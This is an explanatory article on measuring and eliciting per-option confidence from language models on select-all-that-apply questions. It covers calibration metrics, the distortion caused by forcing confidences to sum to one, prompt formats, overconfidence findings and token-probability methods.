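# Eliciting per-option confidence from language models on multi-answer questions

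## What a confidence for each option means

A multi-answer question has a list of options, any number of which may be correct. Exams and surveys usually print it with the instruction "select all that apply". For example, a question might ask which of paracetamol, ibuprofen, aspirin and loratadine relieve a headache. The first three are painkillers and the last treats allergies, so the answer key, the set of correct options, has three members. Evidence that ibuprofen works is no reason to doubt aspirin, whereas in a question with only one correct answer, any evidence for that answer counts against all the others. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-answer question "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?" as an illustration.

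A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can answer questions with one correct answer or several, and can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A single number is often enough when there is one correct answer. On a multi-answer question, though, a model may have good grounds for choosing ibuprofen and be close to guessing about aspirin, and a single number doesn't show that difference. The user wants a probability for each option that matches how often such options turn out correct. Researchers have mostly studied questions with one correct answer. Wang and colleagues say this of methods for estimating confidence, and Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, say it of language model tests and training in general, which typically use questions with four options, one of them correct.

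The multi-answer format has two versions, and the difference matters for confidence. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes both. In a Multiple-True-False item, the student labels every statement true or false without knowing how many are true, and it is possible that none or all of them are. In a Pick-N item, the examiner tells the student how many options are true, and the student has to find them.

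### Who needs the numbers

Content moderation is naturally a multi-answer task, since one post can contain a threat, hate speech and offensive language at once. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at TikTok split the rules on borderline sexual content into 17 subcategories and had a model judge each one separately. The system accepts a label when the model is confident and sends the remaining videos to a person. With labelling quality held at the human level, this cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. This kind of routing depends on accurate confidence. If a third of the labels given 95% confidence are wrong, the system accepts those errors without human review.

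Diagnosis is the other standard example. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that when a model suggests pneumonia, a probability of 20% has very different implications for the doctor than one of 90%. They asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure separately in 660 hospital patients. A patient can have all three conditions or none.

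In medical coding, where someone assigns standard codes to a hospital note, the list of options gets very long. One public dataset used in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) has 8,930 codes. A single confidence that the whole set of assigned codes is right would be nearly useless to the person checking it, who needs to know which codes to look at.

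### From answer keys to options

Per-option confidence is the probability that a particular option is correct, regardless of which other options are correct. It is a marginal probability, equal to the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to all the answer keys that contain the option.

For a question with four options, A to D, a model might assign probability 0.40 to the key {A}, 0.30 to {A,B}, 0.15 to {B,C} and 0.15 to {A,B,C}. Each row below shows one key, with its probability repeated in the column of every option in that key. The last row gives the column totals.

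| Answer key | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.40 | 0.40 | | | |
| {A,B} | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | | |
| {B,C} | 0.15 | | 0.15 | 0.15 | |
| {A,B,C} | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | |
| Per-option confidence | | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The second column adds up to 1, as it must, because exactly one key is the true one. The last row adds up to 1.75. Nothing has gone wrong here: 1.75 is the number of correct options that the model expects. The same figure comes out of the keys directly, as 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 3. In general, if $Y_i$ is 1 when option $i$ is correct and 0 when it is not, and $p_i$ is the confidence in option $i$, then

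$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[Y_i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Y_i\Big],$$

and the right-hand side is the expected size of the answer key. This holds however the options depend on one another.

So the right total for the confidences depends on the information the model has about how many options are correct. The total should be 1 for a question with one correct answer and 3 for a Pick-N item with three. Xu and colleagues tell models that every question has at least two correct answers, so the total should be at least 2. In the hospital data of Gao and colleagues, 43% of patients had sepsis, 16% arrhythmia and 11% heart failure, so well-calibrated probabilities for the three would add up to 0.70 for the average patient. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) describe the output for a multi-label task as one yes-or-no probability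 per label, with no requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

Per-option confidences, like those in the last row, don't determine the probability of a whole answer key. The most probable key in the example is {A}, even though B is more likely correct than not. Multiplying the confidences as if the options were independent gives {A} a probability of 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.24, well below the model's original 0.40. Henning and colleagues treat individual labels and whole sets as separate problems, each with its own notion of calibration. Confidence in a whole set matters if the examiner scores by exact match, giving credit only when the selected set equals the answer key. For tagging, diagnosis and review, the natural unit is the individual option.

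### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence in options matches how often they are correct, so about 70% of the options it gives 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to twenty options across a batch of questions. It is calibrated at that level if fourteen of them are correct, and overconfident by 25 percentage points if only nine are. Calibration can't be judged from a single option, because the option is either correct or not, and 70% confidence is compatible with both.

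The calibration condition can apply to all options pooled together or to each label separately. *Labels in Extremes* (Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues, 2024) calls the per-label version marginal calibration, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a close relative for ordinary classifiers under the name "class-wise". The per-label condition is stricter, and it makes sense for tags such as "hate speech", which mean the same thing from post to post. Option B of one exam question is unrelated to option B of the next, so for exam-style questions the options are usually pooled.

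Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the idea into a number. Sort the options into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct options in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to ten options, six of them correct, and 0.20 to thirty others, again with six correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so ECE is 10/40 × 0.30 + 30/40 × 0 = 0.075. A low ECE does not make a model informative. Twelve of these forty options are correct, so a model that assigned 0.30 to every option would have an ECE of zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also points out this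 weakness.

The Brier score does penalise that kind of evasion. It is the average squared difference between a confidence and the truth coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. If the true key in the running example is {A,B}, the four squared differences are 0.15² for A, 0.40² for B, 0.30² for C and 0 for D, and their average is 0.068. The Brier score comes from a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute difference as an example of a rule that is not proper, because under it a forecaster does best by rounding each probability to 0 or 1.

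AUROC instead measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the running example, if the key is {B,C}, B (0.60) and C (0.30) are both higher than D (0) but lower than A (0.85), so two of the four pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is 0.5. Halving all the confidences would leave AUROC unchanged, so it cannot show that they are too low.

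### What a total of 1 costs

Studies of single-answer questions often use 1 as the target total for the confidences. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had models give a probability for every option and divided each probability by the total when they didn't add up to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summed the confidences over the four options of each question and compared the sum with the ideal of 100% for mutually exclusive choices. This target is right for single-answer questions, but forcing the confidences to add up to 1 on multi-answer questions distorts them, because several options can be correct at once.

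Dividing the confidences in the running example by their sum, 1.75, turns 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0 into 0.49, 0.34, 0.17 and 0. The confidence in A drops from fairly high to slightly below even odds. Averaged over the four keys, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.144 for the original numbers and 0.198 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken numbers do score better if the key is {A} alone, at 0.103 against 0.118.

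The divisor also changes from question to question. When the model expects exactly one correct option, the total is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing, so a reported 0.49 may stand for 0.85 on one question and 0.49 on another. Multiplying by 1.75 would recover the 0.85 in the example, but that total is lost in the division. Ullah and colleagues describe the same effect in classifiers that choose among very large sets of labels. Many of these use softmax, a formula that converts scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If training treats each correct label as a separate single-answer case, then with unlimited data the output for a label tends to its true probability divided by the sum of the true probabilities of all labels. More data will not calibrate such a classifier, because even unlimited data does not remove the divisor.

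How large is the error at a minimum? Take a set of questions, each with $k$ options of which $m$ are correct, where $m$ is at least 1. If the confidences on each question add up to 1, the average confidence over all options is $1/k$. The share of correct options is $m/k$. Average confidence therefore falls short by

$$\frac{m}{k}-\frac{1}{k}=\frac{m-1}{k}.$$

Pooled ECE cannot be smaller than this, because it averages the absolute gaps of the groups. That average is never less than the absolute value of the average gap, in which positive and negative gaps may cancel. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an equivalent bound for classifiers that report one confidence for their top answer, and the same argument applies to options. The bound is zero with one correct option and 2/8, or 0.25, with three correct out of eight.

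When the confidences must total 1, a model that identifies every correct option can have the same ECE as one that has no information about the answer. If three of eight options are correct and the first model identifies them with certainty, the best it can do is give each of them one third and the other five zero. The three correct options are each two thirds too low, so ECE is 3/8 × 2/3 = 0.25. The second model spreads the total evenly and gives every option 1/8, where the true share is 3/8, so its ECE is also 0.25. AUROC separates the two models (1 for the first, 0.5 for the second), which is a good reason to report more than one measure.

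Similar proportions occur in the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, where the toxicity questions have 8 options and an average of 2.56 correct answers, and the biomedical questions have 15 options and an average of 5.67. When $k$ is fixed and $m$ varies, the formula uses the average of $m$. Confidences that total 1 would then have an ECE of at least 0.20 on the toxicity questions and 0.31 on the biomedical ones, whichever model produced them. This is only a lower bound, and a low value can be falsely reassuring. In an even mix of questions with no correct option and questions with two, the average of $m$ is 1 and the bound is zero, although the total is off by one on every question.

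### Three families of methods

The most direct method is stated confidence, where the model writes in its reply how likely each option is to be correct, such as 85% for option A.

A second family of methods infers confidence from the model's behaviour, either from token probabilities (the probabilities the model computes for possible next pieces of text, such as an option's letter or the word "yes") or from how often the model picks an option when it answers the same question several times. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), an early study of GPT-4 on multi-answer exam questions, used repeated answers. If four attempts yield "AB", no usable answer, "B" and "AC", the confidences are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B, 1/4 for C and 0 for D, which add up to 1.25. Letter probabilities, by contrast, share a total of 1, so a model that puts 60% on one label has to put the other 40% elsewhere, as Ma and colleagues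 note.

In the third family, the allocation format, the model divides a fixed total, such as 100 points or a probability of 1, among the options. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model propose a few candidate answers, add "None of the above", and give confidences that must sum to 1.0. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) uses a similar prompt for differential diagnosis, with a list of possible conditions whose probabilities should sum to about 1. A fixed total suits a patient whose symptoms have one cause among those listed, but if a patient has both sepsis and heart failure, the probabilities for the two can average at most 50%.

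## Asking the model to state a confidence for each option

Asking a model to state its confidence requires only a prompt, so the method works even with commercial models that do not provide access to their token probabilities. The meaning of the stated confidence depends on the prompt, which has to specify whether the model rates the options together or one at a time, in numbers or in words, before or after it reasons, and whether it rates the options it rejects. Nearly all the experiments on these choices used questions with one correct answer.

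### All options together or one at a time

The cheapest format asks about the whole list at once:

> Which of these medicines relieve a headache? A) paracetamol, B) ibuprofen, C) aspirin, D) loratadine. For each option, give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is correct.

For separate ratings, the user sends one prompt per option, here four in all:

> Question: Which medicines relieve a headache? Proposed answer: aspirin. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that this answer is correct? Other answers may be correct too.

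Showing the model the whole list helps when options refer to one another, since an option such as "none of the above" has no meaning by itself. But a model trained mostly on lists with a single correct answer may lower its confidence in one option, such as aspirin, because another, such as ibuprofen, looks right. Using a separate prompt for each option keeps the other options out of view but requires more model calls.

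Wang, Ni and colleagues found signs of such rivalry on open questions with one to six correct answers, such as naming one person who won a given prize in a given period. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, listed several candidate answers with a confidence for each, its average confidence fell from 81.9% on questions with one correct answer to 56.9% on questions with six. When it gave one answer and one confidence, the average fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%. Accuracy rose over the same range, from 48.0% to 61.7%, so the drop in confidence was in the wrong direction. These questions had no fixed list of options to rate, so the effect could be larger or smaller on "select all that apply" questions.

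No study seems to have directly compared confidences from joint and separate prompts on multi-answer questions. The nearest evidence is about accuracy. *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on classifying short texts, for example by sentiment or topic, either one per prompt or in batches. Average accuracy was 75.5% for single texts and 72.3% for batches, and it generally declined as the batches grew. However, the texts in a batch were unrelated, so the experiment couldn't detect competition between options, and the models (GPT-4 was the strongest) are now old.

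The order of the options in a joint prompt can also matter. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered four-option factual questions, each with one correct answer. It answered each question 20 times, with the options shuffled between runs. Accuracy and confidence both varied with the order, which the paper attributes to the way token probabilities depend on an option's position. The paper doesn't report the effect on stated percentages separately. A cautious user can ask the question in several orders and average the ratings for each option, though the repeated prompts offset some of the computation that a joint prompt saves.

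### Percentages or named classes

The model can also choose from a list of labels:

> For each option, choose one label for the chance that it is correct: almost none (0–10%), unlikely (10–40%), about even (40–60%), likely (60–90%), almost certain (90–100%).

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used ten such classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares named classes with a digit from 0 to 9 on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using trivia questions that have one correct answer. Named classes gave an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, while digits gave 0.17 and 0.68. The digit prompt was also much shorter, so this is weak evidence for named classes.

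The ranges in brackets matter more than the labels, although models read phrases of uncertainty much as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), most models gave higher numbers to "highly likely" than to "very unlikely". On statements whose truth nobody could check, ChatGPT's numbers matched the human responses slightly better than a typical person's did, at 19.7 against 17.6 on the study's agreement score.

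The confidence phrases a model chooses itself are less orderly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the mean probability behind each phrase that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. "Almost certain" averaged 0.677, below "I think" at 0.710, while "Confident" averaged 0.839 and "I'm confident" 0.645. Ranking these phrases by their ordinary English meanings would give the wrong order. Printing a probability range with each label at least gives the model and the reader the same definition.

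Models rarely use the finer precision that percentages allow, because they round. A user who accepts only labels with a stated confidence above 97% needs that precision.

### Before or after the reasoning

A prompt can demand the numbers straight away:

> Reply with four percentages only. Do not explain.

Or it can ask for an argument first:

> Discuss each option in a sentence or two. Then give the probability that each option is correct.

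Confidence estimates given without reasoning can be almost unrelated to accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models, each small enough to fit on one graphics processor, to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Each question had one correct answer, and the models had no room to reason. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.04.

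Models trained to reason at length do better, though the models compared also differ in other ways. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes a test in which a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The true probability comes from life tables. The correlation between stated and true probabilities averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six others. Some of the reasoning models had an advantage, since over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong evidence that the model had learned the tables' values.

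Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, varied the prompt and kept the models fixed. Two OpenAI models judged how likely a statement about a scene was, given a short description. Reasoning before answering reduced the share of estimates at the extreme ends of the scale from 13.3% to 8.7% in one model and from 18.0% to 10.7% in the other. The statements had no known true probability, so fewer extreme estimates do not necessarily mean better calibration. Jhang also cites Kamath and colleagues (2026), who found that eight reasoning models leaned towards the ends of the scale and that a larger thinking budget made no significant difference.

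Asking for the confidence in a second prompt, after the model has answered, can change the numbers far more. Wang, Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 70B. On questions with one correct answer, its average confidence was 94.8% when it gave the confidence with the answer and 63.6% when a later prompt asked for it, while accuracy was 48.0%. On questions with six correct answers, average confidence dropped from 92.3% to 54.4% and accuracy was 61.7%, so the later prompt turned heavy overconfidence into mild underconfidence. A lower average does not mean that the model separates right answers from wrong ones any better, and Wang, Ni and colleagues describe the overall performance of such second-prompt methods as limited.

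### Every option or only the selected ones

Exam instructions suggest a prompt like this one:

> Select all correct options and state your confidence in each option you select.

If the model replies "A 95%, B 90%", the user doesn't learn its confidence in aspirin or loratadine, which might be 45% and 1%. A reviewer looking for missed answers would want to see aspirin, and an examiner who later decides to accept everything above 40% would need the number. Filling in zero doesn't solve this, because aspirin is correct and a confidence of 0 has a squared error of 1, whereas 45% would have had an error of 0.30.

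Some evidence suggests that selecting is also the harder task. Wang, Kodner and Rambow compared labelling every text in a batch with listing the numbers of the texts that belong to each class. Compared with labelling, accuracy was 12.1 percentage points lower when the model listed all classes in one reply and 32.0 points lower when each class had a separate prompt. Part of the larger loss comes from separate replies that contradict each other, for example by placing one text in two classes. The models could list the numbers when each text was replaced by its correct label, so the difficulty lay in classifying and listing at once. For GPT-4, with ten texts, listing all classes in one reply lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points (from 81.9% to 78.8%), and current models may show no loss. The main reason to rate every option is therefore that selecting leaves options without a confidence number.

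### What "90% confident" means for a rejected option

A prompt that covers every option can still produce unusable data if it asks for a verdict and a confidence together:

> Mark each option true or false and state your confidence.

Suppose the model writes "loratadine: false, 90%". The natural reading is that it is 90% sure loratadine is a wrong answer, so its confidence that loratadine is correct is 10%. A program that copies the number into a column of per-option confidences records 90%. Since loratadine is wrong, this gives a good judgement a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

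Two example replies in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* show how easily confidence numbers with different meanings can be confused. In one, the reply to the statement that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world is "False" with a confidence of 0.85. In the other, the prompt supplies a wrong answer about the Great Wall of China, and the reply is a confidence of 0.15. Both replies reject a claim with the same strength, but the first number is the probability that the verdict is right, and the second is the probability that the supplied answer is right. Each prompt defines its number clearly, but pooling the two sets of numbers without converting them would corrupt both.

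If the model always states its confidence in its verdict, subtracting the number from 100 for rejected options gives the probability that each is correct, and the numbers for accepted options need no change. But a model may sometimes state the probability that the option is correct instead, even within the same reply. "False, 30%" suggests this, because a model that is only 30% sure of "false" should have said "true". Rejected options whose numbers cluster both near 10 and near 90 also suggest that the model is mixing the two. Nobody can then tell whether "false, 60%" means the option has a 60% or a 40% chance of being correct.

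It is better to leave out the verdict and define the number:

> Any number of options may be correct, including none. Judge each option separately. For every option, including those you would not select, write the probability that it is correct, from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). The numbers need not add up to 100.

The first sentence of the prompt should match the rules of the test. If the examiner guarantees at least two correct options, the prompt should include that fact, since a well-calibrated model can use it. The user can then use the numbers to decide which options to select. This wording defines what the numbers mean, but a model can follow it and still be badly overconfident.

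### When independent ratings are rescaled

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a prompt that comes close to this. The prompt asks for a score from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 1 (certainly correct) for each answer choice. It doesn't require the scores to sum to 1, although those in its example do (0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05). Overman and Bayati then divide the model's scores by their sum, which is reasonable because each of their questions has one correct answer.

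With several correct options it erases the distinction between a model that accepts everything and one that rejects everything:

| Independent ratings | Total | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.80 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.04 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.04 |

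Dividing each confidence by the sum of the confidences preserves only the ratios between options. A reply of four zeros, which is ideal when no option is correct, cannot be rescaled this way because its sum is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* applied the same division to single-answer questions and dropped a few such replies.

The loss from rescaling also affects decisions. Overman and Bayati let a cheap model answer alone if its top score leads every other by more than a threshold. Otherwise, a stronger model chooses among the options within the threshold of the top score. In one setting, the fitted threshold averaged 0.40. With ratings of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, the last option is 0.85 below the first, so the stronger model would not consider it. Dividing each rating by their sum shrinks the gap to 0.30, and the stronger model would then consider it. Refitting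 the threshold on multi-answer questions would help on average, but the sum varies with the number of options the model accepts, so no single threshold would suit every question.

### Bunching and overconfidence

The best-known fault of stated confidence is that most of the numbers are high and round. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), the usual source for this, most were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The average ECE for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna was above 0.377. The paper suggests that the models imitate how people write about confidence, since similar numbers are common in the training text.

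Later models still round, some much more than others. In the age-at-death test, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The reasoning models ranged from 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across all the question sets in that study, the 11 models averaged 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time.

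The average combines errors in both directions. When the guess had to fall within one year of the true age, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, OpenAI's o3 averaged 76% confidence and 98% accuracy. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but not by enough, so models are overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones.

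Small models show the most extreme bunching. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B with a minimal prompt for an answer and a percentage. The model gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies but answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly. Its AUROC was 0.554, little better than guessing. Cacioli also cites his own earlier work, which found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

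Newer small reasoning models have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, took ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and they clustered at high values even when the answers were wrong. The clustering persisted in Qwen3-8B after training that rewarded calibration.

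The large models of late 2026 also give too many extreme values when asked for one number, though the evidence comes from a task without known probabilities. Jhang tested 15 combinations of models and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Instead of giving one estimate, the model could write five possible probabilities with a weight for each, which were then combined into a weighted average. This lowered the share of extreme values in all 15 cases, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most cases it also made the estimates less responsive to new evidence, by as much as 13.7 points on the probability scale. The same format could be applied to each option of a multi-answer question, but the reply would be much longer.

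These findings may not carry over fully to multi-answer questions, because most of the studies recorded confidence only in the answer the model had chosen, where high numbers are natural. A model that rates every option also has to produce low numbers, and it might bunch those near zero. The closest test is in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where models rated supplied answers, about half of them deliberately false, that the prompt described as their own. About 52% of the answers were correct, but average confidence was higher than that for all 11 models, ranging from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. That is a reason to present an option as a proposal, as in the aspirin prompt above, without attributing it to the model.

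Another reported fault is that confidences for competing answers add up to more than 1. Jhang attributes this finding to Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026), who had models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each. A total of 1.6 is incoherent if only one candidate can be right, but it may be correct on a multi-answer question. Checking the totals on multi-answer questions requires an answer key, because the average total confidence over many questions should equal the average number of correct options. A model whose confidences total 3.4 on average, on questions that average 2.5 correct options, is overconfident even if no single reply looks wrong.

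### How a model produces the number

A language model might compute its confidence only when prompted for it, or its stated confidence might reflect something it had already computed. Experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B favour the second explanation. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for confidence ending in a colon. The model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

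The researchers found a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers that pass through its layers, that distinguishes high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Shifting the activations along this direction at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token immediately after the line break. This order fits a process in which the model evaluates the answer early, stores the result and retrieves it when it has to write a number.

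The authors also transplanted activations between questions. When they replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did. In a version of the prompt with few words between the line break and the colon, about 21% changed when the colon couldn't draw on the line break. These partial effects suggest that the model also produces the number in other ways.

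The stored evaluation reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. The central result also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for a 0–100 scale, for mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in most tests on a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

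The confidences that models state are often poor, even if the models evaluate their answers internally. In the small model that Cacioli studied, Gemma 3 4B, much of the internal information seems to be lost when the model writes its confidence. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, against 0.554 for the percentages the model wrote. The internal signal also has limits. Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their accuracy from their activations, and on topics far from the training questions, the predictions mostly followed how consistently a model would give the same answer, so a mistake that a model reliably repeats would get a high confidence.

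Stated confidence is related to behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked four models to state their confidence, then repeated the questions with the option of declining to answer. In all four, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for confidence based on token probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

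In most of these experiments the model rates a single answer that it has already given, while Yax and colleagues asked for the estimate before any answer. A prompt that lists four options and asks for four ratings differs from both, because three of the options may be ones the model would never have written. It is not known whether the model stores an evaluation after each option or works out the ratings as it writes them. This matters for choosing between joint and separate prompts, because a separate prompt puts each option where the model's own answer was in the experiments on Gemma 3 27B.

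## Reading confidence from token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so a user can estimate its confidence from these probabilities instead of asking for a percentage. If the provider doesn't return them, the user can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Researchers developed both methods on questions with one correct answer, and they can mislead on multi-answer questions if the user doesn't adapt them.

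### From scores to letter probabilities

Language models write in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each token's score, which makes every value positive, then divides by the sum so that the values total 1. When a prompt lists four options and ends with "Answer:", most of the probability normally goes to the letters A to D. A higher score for A lowers the probabilities of B, C and D, even if their scores stay the same.

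Take the per-option confidences from the earlier example, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, with 0.01 in place of the 0 because a confidence of exactly 0 would need an infinitely low score. Suppose the score of each letter is the logarithm of the odds that the option is correct, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$. The exponential turns the scores back into odds, and softmax divides each by their sum:

| Option | Confidence | Odds | Letter probability |
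|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 5.67 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Option B is more likely correct than not, but its letter has a probability of only 20%. If the options are independent, these four numbers are exactly the probabilities that each option is correct given that only one is, which differ from the probabilities that each is correct when several can be.

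The user cannot recover the original confidences from the letter probabilities alone, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Confidences of 0.36, 0.13, 0.04 and 0.001, whose odds are ten times smaller than the original ones, would produce the same four letter probabilities. A user would select A and B based on the original confidences, but nothing based on the smaller ones. The letter probabilities also total 1, so the lower bound on ECE of $(m-1)/k$ applies to them.

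Studies of single-answer questions use this normalisation. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) took the most probable form of each letter ("B" or "b", for example) and divided the probability of the chosen option by the sum over all options. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) read the five most probable tokens from two commercial models and rescaled the probabilities of A to D to total 1. Five tokens cannot cover a question with eight options, and for any missing letter the user would know only that its probability was no higher than the lowest of the five.

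Letter probabilities work fairly well when there is one correct answer and the model replies without reasoning. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared them with stated confidence in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in named classes and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated in numbers. These results cover only the option the model chose.

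Steyvers and colleagues also used a version that avoids competition between options. For short-answer questions, they showed GPT-4o mini a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and rescaled the probabilities of those two words to total 1. On a multi-answer question, high confidence in ibuprofen would not lower the confidence in aspirin, because each option's probability is split only between "true" and "false".

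### A list written one label at a time

A model that can select several options usually writes them as a list, such as "A, B", so the probabilities at the first letter describe which option comes first. If a model always lists options alphabetically and writes whole answer keys with the probabilities of the earlier example ({A} 0.40, {A,B} 0.30, {B,C} 0.15 and {A,B,C} 0.15), the first letter is A with probability 0.85 and B with probability 0.15. B's confidence is 0.60, but 0.45 of that comes from lists in which B follows A, and this part can be read only after the model has written A. C has a probability of 0 at the first letter because it never comes first, although its confidence is 0.30.

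Ma and colleagues studied how real models behave at each step of such a list. They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in a base version that only continues text, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained further on labelled examples. Most prompts contained ten worked examples. Four datasets supplied the tasks:

- Boxes describes objects moving between boxes and asks what a box contains, so it has a fixed answer key.
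- SemEval asks which of 11 emotions a tweet expresses.
- GoEmotions also concerns emotions, which the researchers merged from 27 into 7.
- MFRC asks which of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty or authority, appear in a Reddit post.

The larger and further-trained models gave nearly all the probability to a single label at each step. On SemEval, the highest probability clustered around 40% in the 8B base model and near 100% in the 70B model trained to follow instructions. After writing its first label, a model typically gave another label an equally high probability, though that label's probability had often been near zero one step earlier. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to end its list.

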